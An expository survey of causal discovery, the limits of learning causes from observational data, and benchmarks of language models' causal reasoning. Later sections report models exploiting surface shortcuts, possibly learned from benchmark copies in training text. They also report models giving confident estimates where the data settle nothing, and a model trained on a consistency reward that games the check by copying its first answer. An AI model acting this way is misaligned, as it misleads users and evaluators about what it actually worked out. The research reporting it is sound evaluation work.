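Continuous optimization replaces the step-by-step search with a single numerical problem. In NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, a table W holds the strength of every possible arrow among d variables, with zero meaning no arrow. The algorithm minimizes the squared error of predicting each variable from its supposed causes, plus a penalty on the total strength of the arrows, subject to

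trace(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

Here W ∘ W is the table with each entry squared. The left side adds up the strengths of all routes that lead from a variable back to itself, so it is zero exactly when the graph has no loops. Because this expression is smooth, an algorithm can adjust all the strengths at once, much as training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and then delete the weak arrows. Computing the constraint takes time proportional to about d³. The output is a single graph, even when the data can only narrow the answer to a class of graphs.

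### A shortcut in simulated benchmarks

NOTEARS and its successors scored very well on simulated data, where researchers know the true graph. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) identified a reason. Simulated variables are usually sums of their causes plus noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect. The paper tested a deliberately crude method that sorts variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On raw data, this method was competitive with the continuous methods. Rescaling every variable to the same variance made its performance collapse and theirs fall sharply.

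A two-variable example shows how this happens. Let load have variance 1, and let seal temperature equal load plus independent noise of variance 1, so that temperature has variance 2. These are the total squared errors for each direction, ignoring the penalty:

| | Load → temperature | Temperature → load |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
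| Temperature in units ten times larger | 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 | 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52 |

The method picks the direction with the smaller error. This gives the right direction in the original units, no basis for choosing after rescaling, and the wrong direction when somebody changes the temperature scale.

Using variances is legitimate if the noise terms have equal variance. Observational data are then enough to identify a linear model with normally distributed noise, as Emadi (2026) notes in *The Causal Description Gap*. But a company that measures temperature in degrees and vibration in millimeters per second has no reason to expect equal variances.

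After 2021, researchers began to rescale their benchmark data, but this did not fully solve the problem. Reisach and colleagues reported in 2023 that the share of a variable's variance that the other variables can explain also tends to grow from cause to effect, and rescaling does not change that share. Some newer simulators therefore rescale each variable as they generate it, before computing the variables it affects.

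### What logs cannot settle

Emadi measures how much information observational data can leave out. One of his constructions can be illustrated by a plant with one main switch, 1,000 valves and 1,000 pumps. Each valve opens when the switch is on, and each pump runs only if the switch is on and all the valves that feed it are open. In normal operation everything is on or everything is off, so the logs are the same whichever valves feed which pumps. No quantity of logs can show whether any particular one of the million possible connections exists. Experiments that force one valve shut at a time reveal every connection, and in the worst case all 1,000 are needed.

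This plant is an extreme case because its valves never vary separately. If every combination of states sometimes occurs and there are no hidden common causes, the graph and the observational distribution together determine the result of every intervention. Without the graph, some ambiguity generally remains, even under faithfulness. In other constructions by Emadi, the gap between interventions and counterfactuals (described for pump 17 in section 2) is just as large.

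Computing time also increases from level to level. Dörfler and colleagues, whose 2025 results Emadi summarizes, studied how hard it is to decide whether any SCM satisfies a given list of probability statements. When the statements use sums of probabilities, the problem is complete for NP^PP at the level of association, PSPACE at the level of intervention and NEXP at the level of counterfactuals. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. NP^PP problems combine a search with a count over possibilities. PSPACE problems need only modest memory but may take exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of the input's length. These results are for the worst case when the graph is not given, so they don't measure how long it takes to compute one effect from a known graph.

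### Estimating an effect from a million records

Even when the graph is known, an analyst can't apply the adjustment formula directly to a large set of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations, and most would never appear in the data. Estimators therefore fit a model that generalizes from the observed combinations to the missing ones.

*An AI-powered Bayesian Generative Modeling Approach for Causal Inference in Observational Studies* (Liu and Wong, 2026) presents CausalBGM, a method that compresses the adjustment variables into a few hidden features. Neural networks model how these features produce the recorded variables. Some features affect both treatment and outcome, some affect only one, and some affect neither. The method adjusts only for those that affect both. It processes records in small batches, so it never needs the whole dataset in memory.

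Liu and Wong tested CausalBGM on up to a million records and, separately, on up to 10,000 adjustment variables. At a million records, only CausalBGM, its predecessor and ordinary linear regression could run, because the other methods ran out of memory or time. On nine partly simulated datasets with 1,000 to 50,000 records and 117 adjustment variables, CausalBGM had the smallest error in estimating individual effects on eight datasets and in estimating the average effect on three.

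CausalBGM can work at this scale because its causal structure is fixed beforehand. It assumes that the recorded variables contain all the relevant confounding information and that the treatment does not affect them. It does not check whether any of the 10,000 columns is a collider, as last week's alarm count is in the pump case.

### Networks trained on simulated causal models

Some researchers now train a neural network once on a huge number of invented SCMs and then apply it to new datasets without further training. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe the training loop:

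1. Draw a random SCM.
2. Generate observational records from it.
3. Replace the treatment's equation with a fixed value and compute the true result.
4. Give the network only the observational records, and adjust its weights so that it predicts the result from step 3.

Only simulation can supply the answers in step 3 for every kind of case and every treatment. Once the network is trained, an engineer would enter the pump logs and get an estimate almost immediately. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) reports a median time of 0.03 seconds for one such network, CausalPFN, on a dataset with 672 records and 75 queries.

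Stith and colleagues compare CausalPFN with Do-PFN and with CausalFM, which *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduced:

| | Do-PFN | CausalPFN | CausalFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Range of outcomes under an action | Average outcome under an action | Difference between two actions |
| Simulated SCMs | Some have hidden confounders | All confounders recorded | Separate networks for three settings |
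| Parameters | 7.3 million | About 20 million | 2.7 million |

CausalFM's three settings are back-door adjustment, the front-door procedure and instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable that changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. An example would be a coin toss that decides which operators are reminded to use coolant.

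In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained a network for 48 hours on a single graphics card and tested it on six kinds of causal graph, with 100 simulated datasets for each. It predicted the results of interventions better than a network trained on the same SCMs to predict ordinary observations, so it had learned more than association. Its accuracy was close to that of methods given the true graph. When a hidden confounder made the effect impossible to identify, it gave suitably wide ranges of answers. However, the graphs in the complexity tests had only four to ten variables.

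Other networks output the graph itself. DCD-PFN (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds each variable's Markov boundary in turn, which is the smallest set of variables that makes it independent of all the rest. The program then removes members of each boundary to see which others drop out. This reveals the direct neighbors and the colliders, and PC's elimination rules are then used to orient as many edges as possible. The output is an equivalence class of graphs.

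Guan and colleagues tested it on graphs, equations and noise levels unlike those it was trained on. They also rescaled each variable's intermediate values, which should remove much of the variance shortcut. The table shows their results for simulated graphs with 20 variables and 800 records, and for measurements of 11 signaling molecules in human immune cells. "Corrections" is the number of connections to add, delete or reorient to get the accepted answer.

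| | Corrections, simulated | True connections found, simulated | Corrections, cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCD-PFN | 14.5 | 30% | 14 |
| DirectLiNGAM | 15.6 | 18% | 15 |
| NOTEARS | 17.1 | 10% | 18 |
| PC (better of two versions) | 18.0 | 11% | 16 |
| GES | 19.8 | 15% | 19 |
| AVICI | 21.8 | 17% | 19 |

AVICI is an earlier pre-trained network that predicts the whole graph at once. The simulated graphs had 19 arrows each, so an empty graph would need 19 corrections, which is fewer than the graphs from GES or AVICI needed. On the cell data, DCD-PFN reported six connections, all correct, and missed 14. The simulated noise was unusually strong, and weaker noise would probably help every method. Still, 20 variables is far fewer than thousands. An engineer with many sensors would need to use prior knowledge to rule out most arrows, such as one from a pump to the work shift.

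The Counterfactual Graph Neural Process predicts counterfactuals without first estimating a causal graph. Stumpf and Quinzan (2026), in *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, train it on pairs of actual and alternative outcomes from simulated SCMs. The network links each variable in the actual case to the same variable in the alternative case. In tests with 10 to 30 variables and seven types of equation, its strongest competitor first estimated a graph with NOTEARS. The network had lower error than this competitor in 25 of 35 comparisons when it was retrained for each number of variables, but in only 10 when it was trained only on ten variables.

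It also answers a different question from the insurer's. Section 2's method forces the coolant on and keeps everything else about pump 17's Tuesday the same. Stumpf and Quinzan use "backtracking" counterfactuals, which leave all the equations intact and ask what background conditions would have led to the coolant being on. The operator might have been more cautious, or the load might have been different, and a different load would by itself change the pump's chances.

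### When the real system is unlike the simulations

A pre-trained network's assumptions come from the simulated SCMs it is trained on. Section 2 gave two graphs that fit the pump logs equally well. Requiring coolant cuts the failure rate by 12.5 percentage points under one graph and raises it by 7 points under the other. If both are equally common in the simulations, the best estimate on average is a cut of 2.75 points, which is wrong under both. More logs would not help. Stith and colleagues report proofs that, in general, estimates approach the true effect as data accumulate only if the effect is identifiable within the simulated family.

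Restricting the family to identifiable cases, as CausalPFN does, avoids this problem, but a network trained only on systems without hidden confounders has not been trained to widen its range of answers when a real system has one. It would treat the worn-pump logs from section 2 as evidence that coolant works. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Do-PFN depends on how well its simulations capture real causal complexity, and Stith and colleagues knew of no published research on the quality of such simulations for causal networks.

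Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, tested the three effect-estimating networks on 40 simulated systems. For each system, they kept the true effects fixed and changed only which extra variables the methods received: the confounder, a variable between treatment and outcome, an instrument, or two noisy measurements of the confounder. CausalFM was the most accurate when given the instrument. In the other three settings, the best method combined an explicit identification formula with TabPFN, a network pre-trained for ordinary prediction.

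They then altered the systems. When they reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome, the true treatment effect stayed the same but CausalPFN's estimates shifted considerably. When they doubled the treatment effect, Do-PFN's estimates did not increase enough to match. The combinations of TabPFN with an explicit formula generally handled both changes better.

Results on more realistic data depended heavily on the dataset. One test used a generative model fitted to records of a job-training program and a survey comparison group. The root-mean-square error in the program's estimated effect on earnings was about $6,600 for CausalPFN, $19,300 for Do-PFN and $20,600 for CausalFM. The best method, an older kind of neural network trained on the dataset itself, had an error of $4,300.

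Jung and colleagues also used three real randomized trials in which the true effect had to be zero, because the "outcome" was measured before treatment began. CausalFM had the smallest errors of the three networks in every trial. A method that tends to underestimate effects would show the same pattern, doing well when the true effect is zero and badly on the job-training data.

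## Can a neural network learn causes from data alone?

A neural network fitted to the pump logs can predict failures well and still give the wrong answer about coolant. Much depends on which columns of the logs it receives. Suppose the logs also record seal temperature, and coolant protects pumps only by keeping their seals cool. Pumps with hot seals fail half the time, and pumps with cool seals never fail. At high load, seals are hot in 60% of the periods with coolant and in all of those without it. At low load, they are hot in 10% and 20%. These figures give the same failure rates as before. With enough logs, three networks that differ only in their inputs would settle on these predictions:

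| Inputs | Failure rate, coolant on | Failure rate, coolant off | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant | 25% | 18% | 0.168 |
| Coolant and load | 30% at high load, 5% at low | 50% at high load, 10% at low | 0.150 |
| Coolant, load and temperature | 50% if the seal is hot, 0% if cool | 50% if the seal is hot, 0% if cool | 0.108 |

The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting a failure as 1 and a survival as 0.

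Every row is correct for pumps run in the usual way, but only the network that receives coolant and load as inputs is a good basis for the company's decisions about coolant. Its predictions, averaged over equal amounts of high and low load, are 17.5% with coolant and 30% without, as in section 2. The coolant-only network makes coolant look harmful. The network that also receives temperature makes coolant look useless because of the masking described in section 2.

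More logs would not expose such mistakes, for the reasons given in Section 1. Choosing the most accurate network would not help, because the network that hides coolant's effect has the lowest error. Adding layers would not help either, since each row is already the best possible prediction from its inputs. An engineer could repair the temperature network by training another network to predict temperature from load and coolant and chaining the two. To do that, she has to know that coolant changes the temperature and not the other way round.

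### Shortcuts

The coolant-only network uses coolant as a sign of high load. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. The shortcut fails under distribution shift. For example, if the company orders coolant on everywhere, the network still predicts a 25% failure rate instead of the correct 17.5%.

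Image networks take shortcuts too. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60,000 pictures of three colored digits. The ink's hue tracked the digit's size, so a network could get the labels right from either shape or hue. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, which produced pictures unlike any in the training data. The networks' answers differed from the shape-based label on 26% of these edits, as often as those of a rule that uses only hue would.

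### Two coins with the same records

A small example proves that no method can avoid this problem using observational data alone. Let X be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, and let Y copy X. An observer sees two zeros half the time and two ones half the time. Now suppose instead that a hidden fair coin sets both X and Y, and that X has no effect on Y. The observer's records look exactly the same. The results of forcing X to 1 are different:

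- If Y copies X, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1.
- If a hidden coin sets both, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2.

A learner that has only records of X and Y cannot tell which case it is in. If it answers 1 or 1/2, it may be wrong by 1/2. The safest answer is 3/4, which is wrong by 1/4 in both cases, no matter how many records the learner has.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general limit on learning causes from observation alone. Models that fit the same records can disagree about what an intervention would do. In the worst case, a learner that only observes will be wrong about at least half the share of possible interventions on which the two most divergent models disagree. More records can rule out some models, but they can't distinguish models that differ only under conditions that never occur in normal operation.

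### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The causal hierarchy has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that for almost any structural causal model (SCM), and for each of the lower two levels, there is another SCM that agrees with it on every question at that level but disagrees on some question at the next level up.

Associations in data alone never determine the effects of an intervention. If some variables in the records are related, a single hidden factor that sets every variable could have produced the same records without any variable affecting another. If none are related, effects could still exist without appearing in the records. In one of the paper's examples, each patient has two hidden fair coins. A patient takes a drug if the coins match, and recovers if the first coin is heads. The drug would also cure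 patients whose coins show tails and then heads, but they never take it because their coins do not match. Taking the drug and recovering are unrelated in the records, but giving the drug to everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

In the step from intervention to counterfactual, "almost all" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. An SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has no chance of being an exception, just as a dart thrown at random at a square has no chance of landing exactly on a line drawn across it. Exceptions do exist, and the coin Y that copies X is one. Once experiments show that Y always takes whatever value X is set to, no hidden differences in response are left, and every counterfactual about the two coins has a definite answer. Engineers design many devices to work this way, such as a switch and a lamp, so "almost all SCMs" does not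 mean almost all the systems people deal with.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a version of this result that does not depend on drawing models at random. The exceptions form a meager set, which is negligible in a precise topological sense. No statistical test can therefore verify an assumption, such as monotonicity (section 2), that is strong enough to yield counterfactuals from experiments in general. This holds even when the order in which the variables occur is known.

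None of this rules out causal inference. Bareinboim and colleagues present the theorem as the reason analysts need assumptions such as a causal graph, and much of their paper is about what a graph makes possible.

### How much information is missing

Emadi asks how many bits it would take to fill the gap. He measures a set of answers by the length of the shortest computer program that prints them. The plant in section 3, with one switch, 1,000 valves and 1,000 pumps, illustrates his main result. A very short program can describe its logs, because everything is on half the time. A program that also predicts what happens when somebody forces one valve shut has to specify which valves feed which pumps.

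The million possible connections allow 2^1,000,000 wirings, all of which produce the same logs. There are far fewer short programs than wirings, so specifying most wirings takes a program of about a million bits. The information missing from the logs grows in proportion to n² for n variables, so doubling the number of variables in the plant quadruples it.

For a randomly wired plant, a learner with unlimited logs has at most a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of getting every answer right. Its estimate of the probability that a random pump stops when a random valve closes will be off by at least 1/4 on average. As in the coin problem, this is because the true probability is 1 if the valve feeds the pump and 1/2 if it does not.

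Emadi designed these systems to be as uninformative as possible. The gap grows only in proportion to n log n if every combination of states sometimes occurs, there are no hidden common causes, and faithfulness (section 3) holds. For 2,001 variables, that is at most about 19,000 bits instead of a million. If the graph is also known, the gap shrinks to a constant. With hidden common causes, the gap can still grow in proportion to n even when the graph is known.

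### Why a more powerful network does not help

Neural networks can approximate practically any function, but *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that this does not guarantee that they can learn an SCM from observational data alone. The paper's neural causal model has one small network for each variable, which takes the variable's parents and some random numbers as inputs. The paper proves that for every SCM there is a neural causal model that gives the same answers at all three levels. It also proves that the Causal Hierarchy Theorem still applies to these models. Training on observational data finds one of the many models that fit, and that model may give wrong answers about interventions.

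The remedy is to give the network a causal graph. Xia and colleagues connect the small networks according to the graph, then search for two sets of weights that fit the data equally well, one that makes the effect as large as possible and one that makes it as small as possible. If the two answers match, the data and the graph identify the effect, and the trained model estimates it. If they differ, the program reports failure. For the pumps with load recorded, both searches should give a failure rate of 17.5% with coolant ordered on.

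This becomes harder with images, because nobody can draw a graph of the pixels. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) group low-level variables into a few meaningful ones, such as the objects in a picture, and apply the graph to those. Their experiments include image data. With this method people have less to specify, but they must still supply causal assumptions about the grouped variables.

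### Pearl's argument and two replies

Pearl's criticism of deep learning (section 1) applies this limit to the whole field. In one of his examples, a shop wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its records may include times when the price was that high, but customers were then reacting to the market conditions of the day. The shop cannot answer its question from these records unless it can recreate those conditions. Some researchers objected that deep learning, unlike curve-fitting, tries to avoid overfitting. Pearl replied that this difference does not matter.

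*The Book of Why*, in a passage that Xia and colleagues quote, says more exactly that deep-learning systems will never answer interventional questions as long as they use only observational data and have no causal model. The two-coin example proves Pearl right under those conditions. The dispute is about how many real systems meet them.

One reply is that many systems can act and learn from the results. If the company decides by coin toss which pumps get coolant, the coolant-only network trained on the new logs will predict 17.5% failures with coolant and 30% without. The network's advice, which was harmful before, is now good because the data have changed. Pearl accepts this point and notes that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by carrying out actions. But the experiment covers only the actions the company tried, and it cannot show what would have happened to pump 17 if it had been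 treated differently.

A system can also choose experiments that rule out wrong models. Khanzadeh and colleagues list candidate models that fit the observations, run an intervention on which they disagree, discard those that predicted the result wrongly, and repeat. They stop when no intervention within the permitted limits can tell the remaining candidates apart. On the colored digits, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to. The result is guaranteed only if the true model was on the original list. In a test where networks bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, some guarantees did not hold, and the method gave no warning. Twenty random checks detected 69% of these failures.

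Another reply is that text describes experiments. A report on a randomized trial of coolant contains interventional data about pumps, even though a language model only reads it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) describes agents that learned a strategy for experimenting by imitating experts, without experimenting themselves during training. When they could intervene in a new situation, they worked out and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models did something similar after reading a few examples of experiments with explanations.

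This reply counters Pearl's conclusion about what such systems can do but does not refute the theorem, because text about pumps contains information that pump readings do not. Emadi therefore notes that his limit on learning does not directly apply to tests that supply a causal graph or a story. A language model's causal knowledge depends on what people wrote. If every manual repeated the mistake that coolant causes failures, a model trained on the manuals would have no basis for correcting it. Section 5 reports how well language models do in practice.

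### Agents that cope with changed conditions

Some researchers turn the question around and ask what a successful system must already have learned. Imagine software that decides whether to keep a repair crew on site. It scores a point if the crew is there when a pump fails or absent when it does not, so it should keep the crew whenever failure is more likely than not. An engineer tells it about a change: each pump will have its coolant forced on with probability q, and otherwise somebody will break it. If r is the failure rate with coolant forced on, the overall failure rate is

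qr + (1 − q)

This equals one half when q = 1/(2(1 − r)). The true r is 17.5%, so software that always decides correctly will send the crew away once q passes 61%. Software that used the misleading 25% would do so only above 67%. The engineer can calculate the r that the software uses by changing q and watching when the decision switches, without looking inside the software.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use such switching points to prove a general theorem. For almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an agent's best decisions under a sufficiently large set of changes reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect the agent's score. If the decisions are slightly worse than the best, they reveal an approximate model that may lack some weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with the causal model can work out good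 decisions after any such change.

The theorem applies only to an agent that does well after interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it cannot observe, and after random mixtures of those interventions. In the basic version, the agent's decision must also not affect the environment, which suits the repair-crew software but not a program that controls the coolant. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The proof also assumes that the agent is told what has changed. This makes its task easier, so an agent that isn't told would need at least the same knowledge.

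The theorem does not show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not determine the causal model, no agent can learn the model from them, and so none can cope with all the changes. This supports Pearl, because a network that has only the logs of coolant and failures lacks the information it needs to become robust, however well it is trained. The theorem does count against the narrower claim that systems without an explicit causal model lack causal knowledge, because a sufficiently robust network must contain equivalent information, whatever its design.

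Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside the training data. Othello is a favorable case, however, because the list of moves completely determines the board, so there are no hidden confounders.

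### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that is given many goals in one unchanging environment. Suppose an agent controls a pump, and an engineer lets it choose between two goals: the pump fails at most k times in the next n runs at a fixed setting, or it fails more than k times. A capable agent will pursue the goal it is more likely to achieve, and its first action can reveal which one that is. By varying k, the engineer can estimate the pump's failure probability from the agent's choices alone.

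The theorem applies to every transition, meaning a change from one state to another after a given action. Let P be the true probability of a transition, n the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The estimate differs from P by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An agent that handles 101 subgoals and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent must have learned a transition probability of 30% to within about 7 percentage points. For a transition probability of 0.1%, the permitted error is about 0.5 points, several times the probability itself. A very capable agent could therefore have learned nothing about a rare kind of failure.

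Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The main theorem also requires that the environment be finite with fixed probabilities, and that the agent see the full state and be able to get from any state to any other. A pump that nobody can repair once it breaks would violate the last condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*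 (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that a simpler set of goals is enough. All these versions show that the agent's choices encode a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

A predictive model of this kind can also leave causal questions unanswered. Suppose an agent reads a pump's temperature and vibration at the same moment. It can predict the next readings after each of its actions, and plan well, without information about whether heat causes the vibration or vibration causes the heat. It would need that information to predict whether the pump would also run cooler if a mechanic bolted it down to stop the vibration. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

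## How well do current language models reason about causes?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. An engineer could use one on the pumps in three ways. She could ask whether overheating damages shaft seals, which the model can answer by recalling information from manuals. She could supply the causal graph and failure rates from section 2 and ask what effect ordering the coolant on would have, which takes a calculation. Or she could report that failures have doubled this month, give the model access to the controls and ask it to find out why, which takes experiments. The strongest current models do well on many tests of recall and calculation, but are much less reliable at finding causes by experiment.

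### The early debate

In 2023, Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan found that OpenAI's GPT models beat earlier methods at answering counterfactual questions. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, point out that the test was simple. Each item typically stated one event and asked what would have happened without it. A similar item about a pump would be "The pump overheated and failed. What if it had not overheated?"

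The same year, Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots" that "may talk causality but are not causal". On this view, a model that correctly links overheating to seal damage is only repeating what people have written. This is a drawback for an engineer with a new question, but not for one looking up a known cause. Models that rely on recall also tend to report causal links where none exist, as GPT models did in a 2023 evaluation described by Zhao and colleagues. One possible reason is that writers often state that one event led to another, but rarely that two events are unrelated.

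Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two tests to separate reasoning from recall. The first, Corr2Cause, uses abstract variables. Each question lists which variables are correlated or independent, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. For example, suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved. Then A must affect C, because C is a collider (section 3).

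The first results were poor. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports Corr2Cause scores for 17 models without special training. The best had an F1 score of 33.4%, ahead of GPT-4. A high F1 score requires accepting most of the valid claims and few invalid ones. Training on Corr2Cause examples raised one small model's score to 94.7%. But according to *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), performance drops sharply when the questions differ from the training examples, and *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that just renaming the variables is enough to hurt performance. The second paper also finds that models that reason at length before answering, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, do better.

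### Computing an answer from a supplied graph

Jin and colleagues' second test, CLadder, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering association, intervention and counterfactuals. Each question contains a short story that includes the causal graph and some probabilities. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that this gives the model all the information it needs.

The earliest models scored only slightly better than chance on CLadder, while recent reasoning models regularly score above 90%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that these high scores reflect causal reasoning. They used CLadder's own program to generate 9,866 new questions. A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, got 87% of them right using only surface features of the text and numbers. Many questions about an action can be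 answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. On the pump logs, comparing 25% with 18% in this way would lead to the wrong conclusion that coolant causes failures.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the description of the graph lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This evidence is limited, because a model can sometimes guess the graph from the story or from which probabilities the question supplies. Removing the probabilities is a stricter test because it makes the answers impossible to calculate, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut GPT-5.2's accuracy over 100 attempts from 100% to about zero.

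On CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The random forest scored 79.1%, so CounterBench must contain surface patterns as well. Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training text, but they cannot confirm this without access to that text.

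Shortcuts of this kind are a less likely explanation for the results in *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026). *CausalDS* draws a new SCM for each case, has a language model write a story around it, and generates a table of data, often with noisy measurements. The tested models can run code on the data. All twelve recovered the causal graph from the stories almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the pass-or-fail tasks in an exam modeled on real datasets and 90.4% in a harder exam, where Claude Fable 5.1 passed 85.4%.

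The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data determined an effect when they did not, usually because the model relied on an instrument. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and an unrecorded property of the soil influences both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument for irrigation (section 3), so it can narrow the range of possible average effects, but determining a single value requires further assumptions about the equations. An economist might be willing to make those assumptions, so some of these errors are less serious than others.

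Still, Leban and colleagues found that models which correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones. An engineer who had recorded neither load nor coolant flow could therefore get a confident estimate from logs that do not support one. The models' 95% ranges also contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Most of the ranges that missed it were centered near it but too narrow.

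### Questions that come without a graph

Most real problems come without a causal graph. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can design a study of a real policy, using 744 published studies as the answer key. A model reads about the policy and its setting, then proposes a comparison group, variables and a method. One common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change over the same period in an untreated one. The pump company could use it if one site adopted a new coolant and another did not.

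The main results cover 74 studies published in 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. GPT-5.1 did best, with 0.578 out of 1 overall and 49.3% for choosing the method. The second score is low, because always choosing difference-in-differences would have matched 42 of the 74 studies, or 57%. However, the answer key contains only the method each study used, and another method might have been just as sound.

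Shi and colleagues also split the work among several copies of a model, with separate roles for theory, method, simulated data, code and criticism. This raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665. The largest gains were in naming the outcome and the control variables, while the score for choosing the method rose only to 51.5%.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Its sources include the *xkcd What If* site and alternate-history forums. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models with 64.62%, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11%. Both are older than the GPT-6 and Claude 5 models in the CausalDS exams.

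These questions have no single right answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, did the grading. The final score is the average of two parts:

- For the process score, GPT-5.4 turns the answer into a diagram of causal links, then checks what share of those links the answer clearly states.
- For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 rates the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether it keeps to the premise and covers the key mechanisms.

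The process score does not measure whether a link is true. An answer that clearly states that coolant wears out bearings would get full credit for that link, even if that is false. A sound argument can also lose marks if GPT-5.4 misreads it. Human reviewers accepted about nine in ten of the links it extracted. Their scores correlated with the automatic final scores at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human reviewers. The 64.62% therefore reasonably indicates how well people would rate these explanations, but not how often the predicted consequences would have happened.

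In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a check called double counterfactual consistency, which needs no answer key. The model answers a question, changes one premise and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. For example, a crew that repairs four pumps a day repairs 20 in five days. At six a day, it would repair 30. Returning to four a day should give 20 again.

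Lin and colleagues tested six small open models. On school math problems, most of the models were accurate more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues see as a sign that the models had memorized solutions. On questions about short computer programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy. They also used the consistency check as a filter, asking again until the first and third answers agreed, which took 3.97 attempts on average. This improved most models' accuracy on math problems with an added "if" condition, but gave mixed results on altered computer programs.

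A model can pass the check by giving the same wrong answer twice, or by copying its first answer into the third step. Lin and colleagues saw this copying when they rewarded a model for consistency and trained it for too long. Changing a number in a math problem is also much easier than working out what a valve does in a machine whose wiring nobody has described. The check tests whether a model can follow a hypothetical premise, which counterfactual reasoning requires, but not whether it can learn causes from data.

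### Finding a cause by experiment

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, tested this third ability by asking language models to repair failing production systems. Each system is a simulated SCM with a realistic setting, such as a greenhouse, a data center or a hospital ward. A hidden cause has reduced its output. The language model can adjust about 25 controls and measure 26 signals, and must recommend a fix within 15 experiments.

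In each experiment, the model either records 400 units as they currently run or sets any combination of controls on 400 new ones. It can also run code on its data. Between turns it keeps only its own notes and the latest result, though its code can still read all the stored data. The names are realistic, but the program assigns each control's causal role at random, so background knowledge helps little. In one greenhouse, the irrigation system runs about 12 times a day when 25.6 would be best, which leads to a nutrient problem and leaf damage. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are correlated with the yield only because the planting group affects all three. Correcting the irrigation raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square meter per week.

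To score a recommended fix, Chen and colleagues simulate it and measure how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

benefit = (U(fix) − U(no change)) / (U(best fix) − U(no change))

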